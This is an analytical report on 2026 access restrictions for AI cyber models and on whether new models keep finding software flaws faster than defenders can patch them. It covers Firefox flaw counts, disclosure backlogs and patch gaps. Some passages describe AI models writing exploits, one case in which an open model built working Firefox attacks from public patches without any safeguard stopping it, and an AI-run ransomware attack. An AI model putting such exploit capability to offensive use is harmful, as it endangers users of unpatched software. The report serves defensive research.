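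A few days before this expansion, OpenAI had announced that it would delay its next model, Astra, because the model's hacking abilities had reached the Critical level in testing. On the company's scale for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, Critical is above High, the rating given to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The delay was short, and OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. Vetted defenders still had to wait for broad access to a version suited to their work. In November, OpenAI was only beginning to expand what it called early testing of Astra for defensive security, through Daybreak Blue.

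GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized version of Astra, followed on November 5. OpenAI rated it Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set for each job. At first, only a small group of approved Red customers could use it.

The higher rating made little difference to the restriction. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers over the following weeks. That tier already had the High-rated model, so the step up to Critical added a few weeks of caution. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year, after releases in April, June and August. By then Google had a similar program, Fairwind, which gave vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model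 without the usual cyber safeguards.

### Anthropic's gate after August

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic found more ways for customers to benefit from its restricted models. It used Mythos 5 to run scans for business customers inside Claude Security, a product that had previously used the company's public models. Anthropic allowed this because, as it explained on August 21, the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model toward an attack. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less that could help with an attack.

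The scans returned a list of flaws with severity ratings and proposed fixes, and a person had to approve every patch. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

The August announcement shows that the arrival of Mythos had not lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's older, less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Vetted security teams could use those models with reduced safeguards through the company's Cyber Verification Program, but everyone else still had the full safeguards.

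Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, after a 5.1 generation. By then, organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through one of two verification programs. It cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text), down from $25 for Mythos Preview in April.

| Restriction | What was withheld, and from whom | Stated end | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
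| Mythos Preview, April 7 | Whole model, from all but about 50 organizations (later about 200) | Strong safeguards, as of June 2 | Mythos 5 replaced it behind the same gate |
| US executive order, June 2 | Wider release, if the developer agrees to a review | Up to 30 days per model; none for the order | No expiry date |
| Fable 5, June 9 | Cyber and biology functions, from the public | None | Similar limits on Fable 5.2 |
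| Export controls, June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals (in practice everyone) | None | Lifted June 30 |
| GPT-5.6, June | Public release | None known | Lifted at the end of June |
| Astra, August | Whole model, from the public | None known | Released in September |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 10 | Whole model, from all but approved Red users | None | GPT-6 Cyber joined the same tier |
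| Mythos 5 in Claude Security, August 21 | Direct use; customers get only scan results | None | Mythos 5.2 open to applications |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 5 | Whole model, from all but selected Red users | All Red users within weeks; none for the public | Vetted users only |
| Mythos 5.2, November 9 | Whole model, from organizations without approval | None | Vetted users only |

### Did the limits roll forward or loosen?

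If the treadmill argument is right, restrictions should carry over to each new generation of frontier models, and at first sight they did. From April 7 to November 9, Anthropic never offered its strongest model to the public without special limits. It restricted access to each new Mythos model, and OpenAI placed similar restrictions on its specialized cyber models.

But one long restriction would have looked the same from outside. If defenders needed a year to prepare for Mythos Preview, a restriction would have been in place from April to November even if Anthropic had trained no newer models. Seven months is too short to tell the two explanations apart from timing alone.

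A better test is whether older abilities became publicly available as newer ones were restricted. If each restriction were temporary, as in the model with D and T, the hacking skills of Mythos Preview should eventually have reached ordinary users while Mythos 5.2 stayed restricted. Anthropic has announced no such release. Mythos Preview's users moved on to its successor, and the public versions of the later models still came with strong cyber safeguards. The restriction expanded to cover more advanced abilities, but the level of ability at which it began stayed roughly the same. This looks more like a lasting restriction on one kind of work, with exceptions for approved users, than a series of temporary limits.

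There is also good evidence that the limits loosened. Within two months, Anthropic went from withholding a whole model to withholding some of its functions. Anthropic's program grew from about 50 organizations to about 200. Business customers could then use Mythos 5 for scans, and by November any organization with a suitable purpose could apply. OpenAI's most permissive cyber model would carry out 57% of advanced requests in one generation and 95% in the next.

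These figures don't all measure the same thing, though. A company that receives a list of flaws from Claude Security cannot do what a Glasswing partner can do with Mythos itself. The trend also reversed sharply in June, when the export controls cut off everyone's access to both models. The fix that brought Fable 5 back online also blocked more harmless work than before.

The limits loosened more for some users than for others. Someone who wanted Fable 5 for writing or ordinary programming had no access in April but nearly full access by July. A hospital's security contractor had several new ways to get the strongest tools by November. But an unapproved independent researcher who wanted to develop exploits had gained almost nothing, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% shows.

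The restrictions that clearly ended were the export controls, the hold on GPT-5.6 and the delay of Astra. Each kept an entire model from the general public, and none lasted more than about two months. The limits that survived had exceptions for vetted customers. One likely reason is that a developer earns nothing from a model it withholds from everyone, but can sell access to a restricted tier. Shao describes cybersecurity as an important way for OpenAI to gain more business customers, and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Developers may therefore keep restricting access for commercial reasons even if new models stop creating new dangers.

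None of the access programs had an expiry date. The closest thing to one was the executive order's 30-day maximum, which applies to the government's review of a single model. The export controls ended after a new classifier and a set of promises, and Anthropic released Fable 5 when it trusted its safeguards. No restriction ended because defenders had finished preparing. Neither the companies nor the government had tied the end of a restriction to a measure of defense, such as the share of serious flaws that users had patched, so faster patching would not automatically have lifted any of the restrictions.

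## Does each new model find flaws that the last one missed?

The treadmill argument holds only if attackers steadily gain new openings. If a program contains a fixed number of flaws and defenders keep removing them, each search should eventually find fewer than the one before, and new offense windows should open less often. But if each generation of models can find flaws that its predecessors could not, new openings will keep appearing as long as models improve. A new model can also open a window by turning a known flaw into a working attack.

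Models from two companies have searched Firefox repeatedly, and Mozilla has published unusual detail about the results.

### The Firefox record

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox's source code for two weeks and found 22 unknown vulnerabilities. Fourteen were of high severity, nearly a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026). Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped find another 81, all of high severity, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026).

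| What the figure covers | Flaws | High severity | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reports, fixed in Firefox 148 | 22 | 14 | Opus 4.6 |
| Mozilla's first Mythos scan, fixed in Firefox 150 (April) | 271 | 180 | Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI's reports, announced November 5 | 81 | 81 | GPT-6 Cyber |
| All fixes in Firefox 159 (October 27) | 167 | 108 | People and AI models |
| All fixes in Firefox 161 (November 24) | 110 | – | People and AI models |

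The counts in the first three rows rise and then fall, but they come from very different searches. After fixing the 22 flaws Anthropic had found with Opus 4.6, Mozilla built its own harness, a program that sets a model to work on one file at a time, lets it run tests, and discards suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce. Using that harness, Opus 4.6 found many more previously unknown flaws, including some ways out of the sandbox, the sealed-off process in which Firefox runs each website. So 22 understates what Opus 4.6 could do, and some of the rise to 271 came from a better method. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the models and the harness but doesn't separate their effects.

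flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?* argues that this is not a measurement, because a measurement would compare results before and after a single change. This objection is fair against any claim that Mythos Preview was twelve times better than Opus 4.6. A proper test would run both models in the same harness, on the same code and with the same budget. But all 271 flaws were real, and Mozilla fixed them.

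Mythos Preview found more than 271 bugs in total. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outside researchers reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. Mythos Preview found about a third of those 111, but the fixes went into other releases. Other AI models found roughly another third, and older techniques such as fuzzing found the rest.

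The three AI counts probably don't overlap. Mozilla had already fixed the 22 when it prepared Firefox 150, and OpenAI described its 81 as previously unknown. But the 81 very likely overlap with the 167 fixes in Firefox 159, so adding the two figures would count some flaws twice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) passes on a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the advisory for that release. If Firefox 159 fixed all 81, they would make up three quarters of its high-severity fixes.

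The Firefox flaws that OpenAI reported may not all have been found by the same model. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 154* (2026) credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI in August, and Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits her with several flaws. Advisories name the person who reported a flaw but not the model that found it, so the August finds could have come from an earlier model than GPT-6 Cyber.

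A change in how Mozilla reports bugs makes the advisories even harder to compare. Each entry has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs that it had found internally under three CVE numbers. By Firefox 158, it was publishing a separate advisory for every bug. The CVE count would therefore rise sharply in the fall even if Mozilla had fixed the same number of bugs as before. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign numbers to flaws they discover themselves.

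Firefox also moved to a two-week release cycle in September, so each release now covers less time. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) counts 167 fixes in that version, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) rates 52 of them moderate and seven low. Two such releases a month would bring more than 330 fixes, not far below April's 423. The comparison is rough, since some of the fall's flaws were surely in code written since the spring. Still, Mythos Preview clearly had not come close to finding every flaw that existed in the spring. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) counts 110 fixes in Firefox 161, which could be the start of a decline or an ordinary fluctuation.

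### Can anyone estimate how many flaws remain?

The security researcher Dan Geer has suggested estimating the number of software flaws with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose an ecologist nets a pond twice, with the same effort each time, and keeps the fish. The first haul is 40 fish and the second is 24. The second haul is 40% smaller because the first removed 40% of the fish. If 40 fish were 40% of the population, the pond originally held 100.

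In general, if the two hauls are n₁ and n₂, the share caught each time is p = (n₁ − n₂)/n₁. The original population is then

N₀ = n₁/p = n₁²/(n₁ − n₂).

With 22 flaws found in the first search and 271 in the second, the formula gives a total of about −2 flaws, because it assumes that both searches catch the same share of the flaws present, and the second search of Firefox was far more powerful than the first. With 271 and then 81, the formula gives an estimated total of 387 flaws, of which the two searches would have removed 352 and left 35.

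The second estimate looks more believable, but it depends on the same assumption and produces inconsistent results. All 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found were of high severity, so it is fairer to compare them with the 180 high-severity flaws in the April scan. That comparison implies that Firefox originally had 327 high-severity flaws and still has 66, which is inconsistent with the second estimate's total of only 35 remaining flaws of any severity.

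The result is also very sensitive to p₂, the share of the remaining flaws that the second searcher caught, and counts alone aren't enough to determine p₂. The original stock is n₁ + n₂/p₂, so the estimate of 387 implies that p₂ is 70%. If GPT-6 Cyber caught only 20% of the remaining flaws, the original stock was 676, and if it caught 10%, the stock was 1,081.

GPT-6 Cyber was also not really the second searcher, because between April and November Mozilla kept scanning with other models and outside researchers kept sending reports. That left fewer flaws for OpenAI to find, although programmers added some as they wrote new code. The searches also may not have covered the same code, since Mozilla had pointed its models at selected files and functions in the spring.

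The fall releases provide a rough check. Firefox 159 and 161 together fixed 277 flaws. Even if those included all 81 of OpenAI's, the other 196 would be more than five times the 35 that remained according to the formula. New code may explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

The overlap between independent searches would be more informative than the number of flaws each one finds. If two searchers keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few others they could find. In May, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found. The patch came two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers demonstrate attacks for prizes. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some of those teams may have been planning to use the same flaw, but they could have withdrawn for other reasons. SiliconANGLE also reports that OpenAI's coding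 agent, Codex, flagged patterns in the small networking program dnsmasq that matched four of six vulnerabilities later given CVE numbers.

Both cases suggest that models and human experts find many of the same flaws, as one would expect if the total number of flaws were fairly small. But OpenAI chose these examples to show what its models could do, and six flaws are too few to support an estimate. The Firefox case is also evidence that one good sweep is not enough, because GPT-5.5 found its flaw after Mythos Preview's first big scan.

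### Mozilla's argument that flaws will run out

Mozilla nevertheless thinks defenders can win. *The zero-days are numbered* argues that software companies could previously, at best, make attacks very expensive, because a browser has too much exposed code to defend completely and an attacker needs only one hole. Automated tools also missed flaws that a skilled person could find by reasoning through the code, so an attacker could spend months of expert labor on one bug with little risk that a machine would find it first. A model that can find whatever a human expert can takes away this advantage, because it makes finding flaws cheap for defenders too.

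This works only if there are no further flaws that today's models and people cannot see. Mozilla says it has found no type of flaw that humans can detect but Mythos Preview cannot. It also says it has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla disagrees with some commentators who expect future models to reveal entirely new forms of vulnerability. It argues that Firefox's complexity is limited because people designed it in modules so that others could reason about whether it works correctly. Mozilla concludes that Firefox's defects are finite and that finding them all is becoming possible.

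The treadmill could continue even if the number of flaws is finite, because a stock of 10,000, for example, could supply attackers through many generations of models. Two weeks after that post, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they were pleased with their progress but that they "haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox".

The claim that a human could have found every flaw also relies on hindsight. Mozilla's published sample included a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old bug that expert researchers had missed all that time. A bug is often easy to understand once a test case triggers it, but that doesn't mean anyone would have paid for the search that uncovered it. Later models could keep finding familiar types of flaw in places that are harder to reach. Brian Grinstead described the bugs left for each new Claude model as fewer and subtler, which fits this pattern. The treadmill can continue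 as long as the remaining flaws are useful to attackers, even if none are of a new type.

Mozilla qualifies its optimism in a footnote. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the complexity of bugs may grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. Mozilla considers it essential to keep critical software understandable to humans. Its optimism therefore depends on how each software maker writes code from now on, which Mozilla can decide only for its own products.

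Failed attacks provide better evidence for Mozilla's side. Researchers had reported several sandbox escapes that exploited the same weakness in Firefox's design, and Mozilla changed the design instead of patching each one separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw many attempts to escape in the same way, which the change had stopped. A change like this removes a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has found yet, so it is more likely to hold up against the next model than a patch for a single bug.

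Mozilla also planned to have models check every change to Firefox as programmers submit it. If that works, fewer new flaws will replace the ones that engineers remove.

### Evidence from other software

Counts from a live project reflect both the model's ability and everything else that changed. Giving successive models the same targets allows a cleaner comparison. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular describes doing this with real software and hardware that contained no planted flaws. Some challenges required the model to find a new vulnerability, while in others it could succeed by exploiting a known one.

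| Challenge level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model's success rate was at least double its predecessor's at every difficulty level below elite. This is strong evidence that it could do things the older model could not. OpenAI released the two only about two months apart. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a loose guide to what is difficult for a model. Neither model solved an elite challenge, which suggests that later models have flaws left to find.

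Models from two companies found different old flaws in OpenBSD. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw by April. By June, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's models had found one that was 23 years old. Anthropic's search may not have covered the code containing the second flaw, but even so, one search had not been enough to find all the system's flaws.

The record for the Linux kernel is harder to interpret. In the spring, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini used Claude to find a flaw dating from March 2003 that had survived more than two decades of audits and fuzzing. AI Beat (2026) lists five confirmed patches from this work. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI gave Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. The increase doesn't measure how much the models improved, because it compares patches with reports and because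 OpenAI used an automated pipeline that worked through a huge number of flaws. But there is no sign yet that Linux is running out of serious flaws.

Long before language models could find software flaws, researchers were arguing about whether the flaws run out. Eric Rescorla concluded in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. A constant rate would mean that searching had done little to reduce the number of flaws left. *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's study of seven and a half years of OpenBSD, found strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws in the oldest code were becoming less frequent. But the decline was slow, and the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

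Both of the old OpenBSD flaws that AI models found in 2026 were already in the system when Ozment and Schechter finished counting its reported flaws. The decline in reports they measured was real, but it reflected what the people and tools of the time could find. A similar decline in Firefox reports would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the next generation of models will find few flaws.

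New code also keeps adding flaws. Geer (2019), in *Curves of Error*, multiplied 40 flaws per thousand lines by 100 billion lines of code to get 4 billion new flaws a year worldwide. Only some of these are security flaws, and experts disagree about the share. His estimate is from before AI models wrote much code, so it can't be used to judge whether their code has more flaws or fewer. It does show why a single sweep, however thorough, is not enough for software that people are still changing.

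### New attacks on known flaws

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and models have not improved at both at the same time. Anthropic reported that by late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete almost every task in CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Reproducing a flaw only requires triggering it, for example by crashing the program. Taking control of the program is much harder. Models improved sharply at this second skill between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with successful Firefox exploits rising from two to 181. Both models worked on the same flaws, so the increase came from better exploitation rather than from new vulnerabilities.

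Something similar happened with Linux in the fall. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research harness. This comparison is better controlled than the Firefox counts, but GPT-6 Cyber had special security training and GPT-5.6 Sol was a general model, so not all of the difference comes from the new generation.

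Refusals can also distort such comparisons. On RemoteExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in widely used server software, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model it is based on, completed none because it refused them all. Astra's score reflects how OpenAI trained it to behave and is little evidence of what it could do.

The gain from one specialized model to the next was much smaller than the more than fivefold increase on Linux, though still large for three months. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%.

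A new generation can also make an existing ability cheaper to use. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. An attacker with a fixed budget could try to exploit more flaws, even if the newer model were no more capable.

A new model can also raise the value of flaws that defenders had put aside. GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than people had thought. Mozilla usually rates a bug by the type of error, without writing an exploit, and assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit any bug it rates as high. Because of this caution, it fixes many flaws before any model can exploit them. Bugs with lower ratings may wait longer, and a better model can suddenly make one of them urgent.

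Not every exploitable flaw gives attackers a serious advantage. According to Mozilla, a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker must also get past the sandbox and the operating system's protections. Real attacks generally combine several flaws, so there are fewer ways in than there are flaws. A model that is good at combining flaws would narrow that gap.

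The two ways of opening a window are also connected, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, but the changed code is public. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, can turn Firefox patches into attacks on older versions. A sweep that removes 271 flaws from the latest Firefox therefore also gives attackers up to 271 leads against anyone who hasn't installed it, even if the latest version has no flaws left.

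## How long do defenders take to turn a discovered flaw into protection?

The defense time, D, covers every step from finding a flaw to installing the fix, including confirming and reporting the flaw and writing, testing and publishing the repair. Anthropic gave two weeks as the average time to patch one serious bug. D is much longer because a new model exposes thousands of flaws at once, and D lasts until defenders have dealt with most of the dangerous ones.

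AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other step. In June, Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now "verifying, disclosing, and patching" what models like Mythos find. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program, similarly names validation, maintainers' time and users' ability to absorb patches as the new limits.

### Confirming and reporting

A model's finding is only a candidate until someone reproduces it and works out whether an attacker could use it. Anthropic (2026) tracks this work for open-source software on a public dashboard. These were the totals on November 2:

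| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, about 6,000 of which the firms had reviewed. Over the next 25 days, the company added nearly 9,000 candidates but only a few hundred reviews, so the share reviewed fell to about one in six.

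Anthropic has responded by passing more of the checking to maintainers. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for all its findings. The service it launched in October lets projects request scans and sort the results themselves.

Maintainers still have to assess the reports they receive. As Mozilla pointed out in May, answering a plausible but wrong report takes far more effort than producing one. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the very widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had assessed most of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed only six, all of low severity. The outside firms' confirmation rate was much higher, at 94%, but it covers only the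 candidates they reviewed and includes bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers will never fix.

More checking before a report goes out probably speeds up the later steps. In *Glasswing* (2026), KIberblick, a German website that runs its own small search for flaws, says it sent 120 reports to 15 projects. Each report included a demonstration that the maintainers could reproduce, and they have fixed 80% of the flaws. Maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, though KIberblick's figures are its own and its projects may have been easier ones.

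Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that different models increasingly find the same bugs, so nobody can count on a flaw staying private for months. The shorter deadline may persuade some maintainers to act sooner, but it doesn't give them more working hours, and details of a flaw can now come out before a fix exists. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for hard-to-update software, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard.

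### Writing and testing the fix

AI has become much better at writing patches. The US defense research agency DARPA held a contest in which automated systems tried to repair flaws that the organizers had planted in real programs. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, by Aggarwal and Singh of the security company HackerOne, reports that the best systems patched 25% of the flaws in 2024 and 68% a year later. Many of Anthropic's partners already draft patches with Mythos. But someone still has to check that a patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else, and Aggarwal and Singh note that most organizations still handle flaws one at a time, with several handoffs between teams.

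Companies with large staffs have still greatly increased the number of flaws they fix. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Google fixed a record 429 in its Chrome browser in June, according to 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026).

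The Firefox team reportedly now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. The number of fixes grew much faster, from 20–30 a month in 2025 to roughly 220–330 a month this fall. If the team stayed about the same size, the labor per fix fell by roughly three quarters. AI probably accounts for part of the drop, though the newly found bugs may also have been easier to fix.

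Mozilla moved people onto fixing the 271 flaws from the first Mythos scan, and more than 100 of them contributed code, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. Last winter, it had also treated more than 100 bug reports from Anthropic as an emergency and fixed most of them within weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The Axios article adds that many open-source projects have small teams and few security staff.

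Volunteers who maintain a program in their spare time can't reassign 100 engineers to fix flaws, so they patch more slowly. On May 22, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). (Anthropic's May figures of 530 reports and 75 fixes covered only serious flaws.) Even if all 629 patches in the November total were for flaws on the May list, about 60% of that list would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of those reports were probably duplicates or bugs not worth fixing, so the share of dangerous flaws still unpatched is likely lower.

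The security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the detailed ledger behind the dashboard, and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but not fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the fixed total had risen by just 15 since early September. KIberblick explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report. Anthropic's figure is therefore the better guide to how many flaws remain, although neither number includes what partners like Microsoft fix in their own products. On either count, more than 85% of the reports had no known fix.

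Repairs go faster when one organization controls every step. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of these may have been minor, but Anthropic did not have to persuade anyone outside the company to accept a patch or wait for customers to install it.

The need to test patches slows even rich companies, because a rushed patch can crash the machines it should protect. According to 何, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the huge number of flaws found by AI could cause more outages if companies handled them badly.

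### Why a published fix helps attackers

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see where the mistake was, then look for a way to trigger it on machines that still run the old version. The danger lasts for the patch gap, the time from when a fix is published until users install it.

Part of Firefox's patch gap comes before users can update, because fixes appear in its public source code before Mozilla ships the version that contains them. Mozilla describes these changes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). This worked fairly well while few people had the skill to recognize a security fix and build an attack from it.

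At the end of October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, which tested whether an open-weight model could now do that work. They used GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. They gave it a copy of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public when that version of the browser came out. KIberblick adds that the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and then let it work without further help. To succeed, GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without a further click.

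It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

An attacker starting from nothing would have paid more, since the researchers spent over $100,000 in total, partly on building a realistic test environment. Published fixes were also not enough by themselves, because every attack on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, which should make such attacks harder. The researchers spent about as much on similar attacks against Chrome, and all of them failed. Still, for nearly six weeks, someone with moderate funds and no access to a restricted model could have attacked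 Firefox users whose browsers were up to date.

Keeping source code secret helps less than it used to. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview worked from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM 5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to the public release faster. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

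### Installing the fix

Browsers mostly update themselves. In many other systems, an administrator has to test each update and choose when to install it, and AI has not obviously made this faster. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median time to fully resolve a flaw on that list has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Aspen Digital. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack is under one day. Since organizations have good reason to fix the flaws on CISA's list first, less urgent repairs probably take longer than 43 days.

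### Have attackers taken advantage of the delay?

Slow fixes leave defenders less exposed than the delays might suggest, because attackers exploit few of the recorded flaws. More than 100,000 flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic.

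If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles, from perhaps 700 to 1,400. That share also reflects a time when few people had the skill to write an exploit, so attackers had to choose their targets carefully. If a working attack costs $1,000, they can afford to exploit more of the flaws that defenders leave open.

The clearest recent test came from PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation,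 according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a short time, and the lack of reported mass attacks was partly due to organizations making their own sites harder to reach. Still, many people reacted within days to flaws they took seriously.

Other evidence is less comforting. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a "Black October" of critical flaws, including the ones in PHP, and then a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert reads reports of strained emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) mentions outages and cyberattacks that caused severe disruption in the United States and elsewhere that fall, but doesn't trace them to flaws found by AI. According to Aspen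 Digital, the security company Sysdig reported in July what is probably the first documented ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent.

Defenders could also shorten D by predicting which flaws attackers will use. If that is only about one flaw in 70, they would have far less to repair. CISA now has federal agencies rank flaws by whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would do. Ranking becomes less useful if attackers become less selective because exploits are easier to make.

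### Estimates for each group

No one has measured D directly. The ranges below are rough judgments based on the figures above. They start when defenders first get access to a model like Mythos Preview.

| Group | Estimated D | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed vendors with automatic updates | 2 to 6 months | Writing and testing hundreds of fixes |
| Volunteer open-source projects | 1.5 to 4 years | Maintainers' time |
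| Hospitals and utilities | 1 to 3 years | Waiting for vendors, then testing and scheduling |
| Devices that nobody updates | Until replacement or isolation | No fix, or no way to install it |

For well-staffed vendors, the low end reflects how quickly Mozilla fixed its first large batches. The high end allows for flaws that a first sweep misses, since Firefox releases in the fall still contained more than 100 fixes each. If new offense windows open only once a year, these vendors could finish in time, with D/T at a half or less. Some commercial products don't belong in this group. Matthews reports that the security firm Alt Security privately disclosed dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems, and that many still had no fix in late November.

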